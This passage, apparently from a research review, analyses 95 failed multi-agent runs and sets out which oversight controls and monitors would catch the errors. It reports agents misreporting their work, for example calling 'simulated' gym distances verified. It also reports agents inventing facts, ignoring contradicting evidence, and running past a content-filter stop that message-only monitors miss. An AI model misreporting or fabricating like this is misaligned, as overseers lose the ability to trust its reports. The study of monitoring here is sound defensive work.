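Wang and colleagues, who also reconstructed the Alex Turner run, examined how errors spread in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Of these, 88 came from a public collection called Who&When. In those 88, the error began a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the failure was 67% of the run.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those 68 runs, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

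An agent or a tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%), but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action without correcting the false belief behind the error, so the same problem came back.

This result is partly due to the choice of runs. If a response had removed the error, the run would probably have succeeded, and the study would have left it out. Most successful runs in the Terminal-Bench study included a recovery. The 95 failures therefore show what unsuccessful responses look like, but they can't show how often agents respond successfully.

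The study also estimated which controls could have both detected the error and acted on the part of the system that the error affected. More than one control could count for the same run.

| Control | Share of the 95 runs |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Task contract that fixes the requirements and permitted actions at the start | 67% |
| Re-checking beliefs against the environment | 43% |
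| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 40% |
| Record of where each stored fact came from | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

Human review was not the most direct control in any run. A record of sources was the most direct in 20 runs, more than any other control, mainly because it would have exposed facts an agent had invented. Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the mistake.

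All these figures are rough because Claude annotated the runs, with a separate instance for each, and the researchers have not yet compared its labels with a second set made by people. In 59% of the Who&When runs, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of where an existing human label placed the decisive mistake, although the two labels mean slightly different things.

Nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place, so an independent judge might have read the evidence and still missed the error. The study also included no successful runs, so it could not measure false alarms. The tasks were mostly question answering, and in 92 runs the agents took no action that affected a shared or outside system. The estimates therefore provide little evidence about lock-outs on live servers.

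Some failures also had a cause outside the agents. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by an agent team called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter stopped the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A monitor that reads only the agents' messages would not detect this.

### Matching errors to oversight

In the table below, "measured" means an experiment tested people or a monitor on that kind of error. "Inferred" means the entry follows from the information the reviewer has, or from a judgement about past runs.

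| Error | Oversight that can reveal it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The plan lacks a necessary step | Plan approval | Measured: 79–89% of people who could not edit trusted such plans (He and colleagues) |
| Every step is possible, but the order is harmful | Plan approval, or a monitor with rules about order | Inferred for people |
| A prerequisite has stopped being true since the agent made its plan | Action approval that shows the current state, or an automatic gate | Inferred for people; measured for gates that check files and packages |
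| Several steps together use too much of a resource | Plan approval with a running total | Inferred for people |
| A single command is clearly dangerous | Action approval, or a monitor | Measured: people caught 13.6%, a classifier 89% (Anthropic) |
| An action is harmful because of earlier steps | Action approval with the history, or a monitor that keeps one | Measured for forbidden data transfers: people refused 64% with a log and 73% with linked steps, and a monitor detected 86% (Hossain and colleagues); inferred for ordering errors |
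| The agent relies on an invented value or a false belief | Review of the finished run, or an independent judge | Measured for people: they recognised 39–65% of wrong answers (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues); inferred for judges: 74% of failed runs (Wang and colleagues) |
| The agent forgets a final step, such as restoring an account name | Review of the finished run | Inferred |
| The agent destroys something it still needs | Plan or action approval; review of the finished run comes too late | Inferred, except where the command is clearly dangerous |
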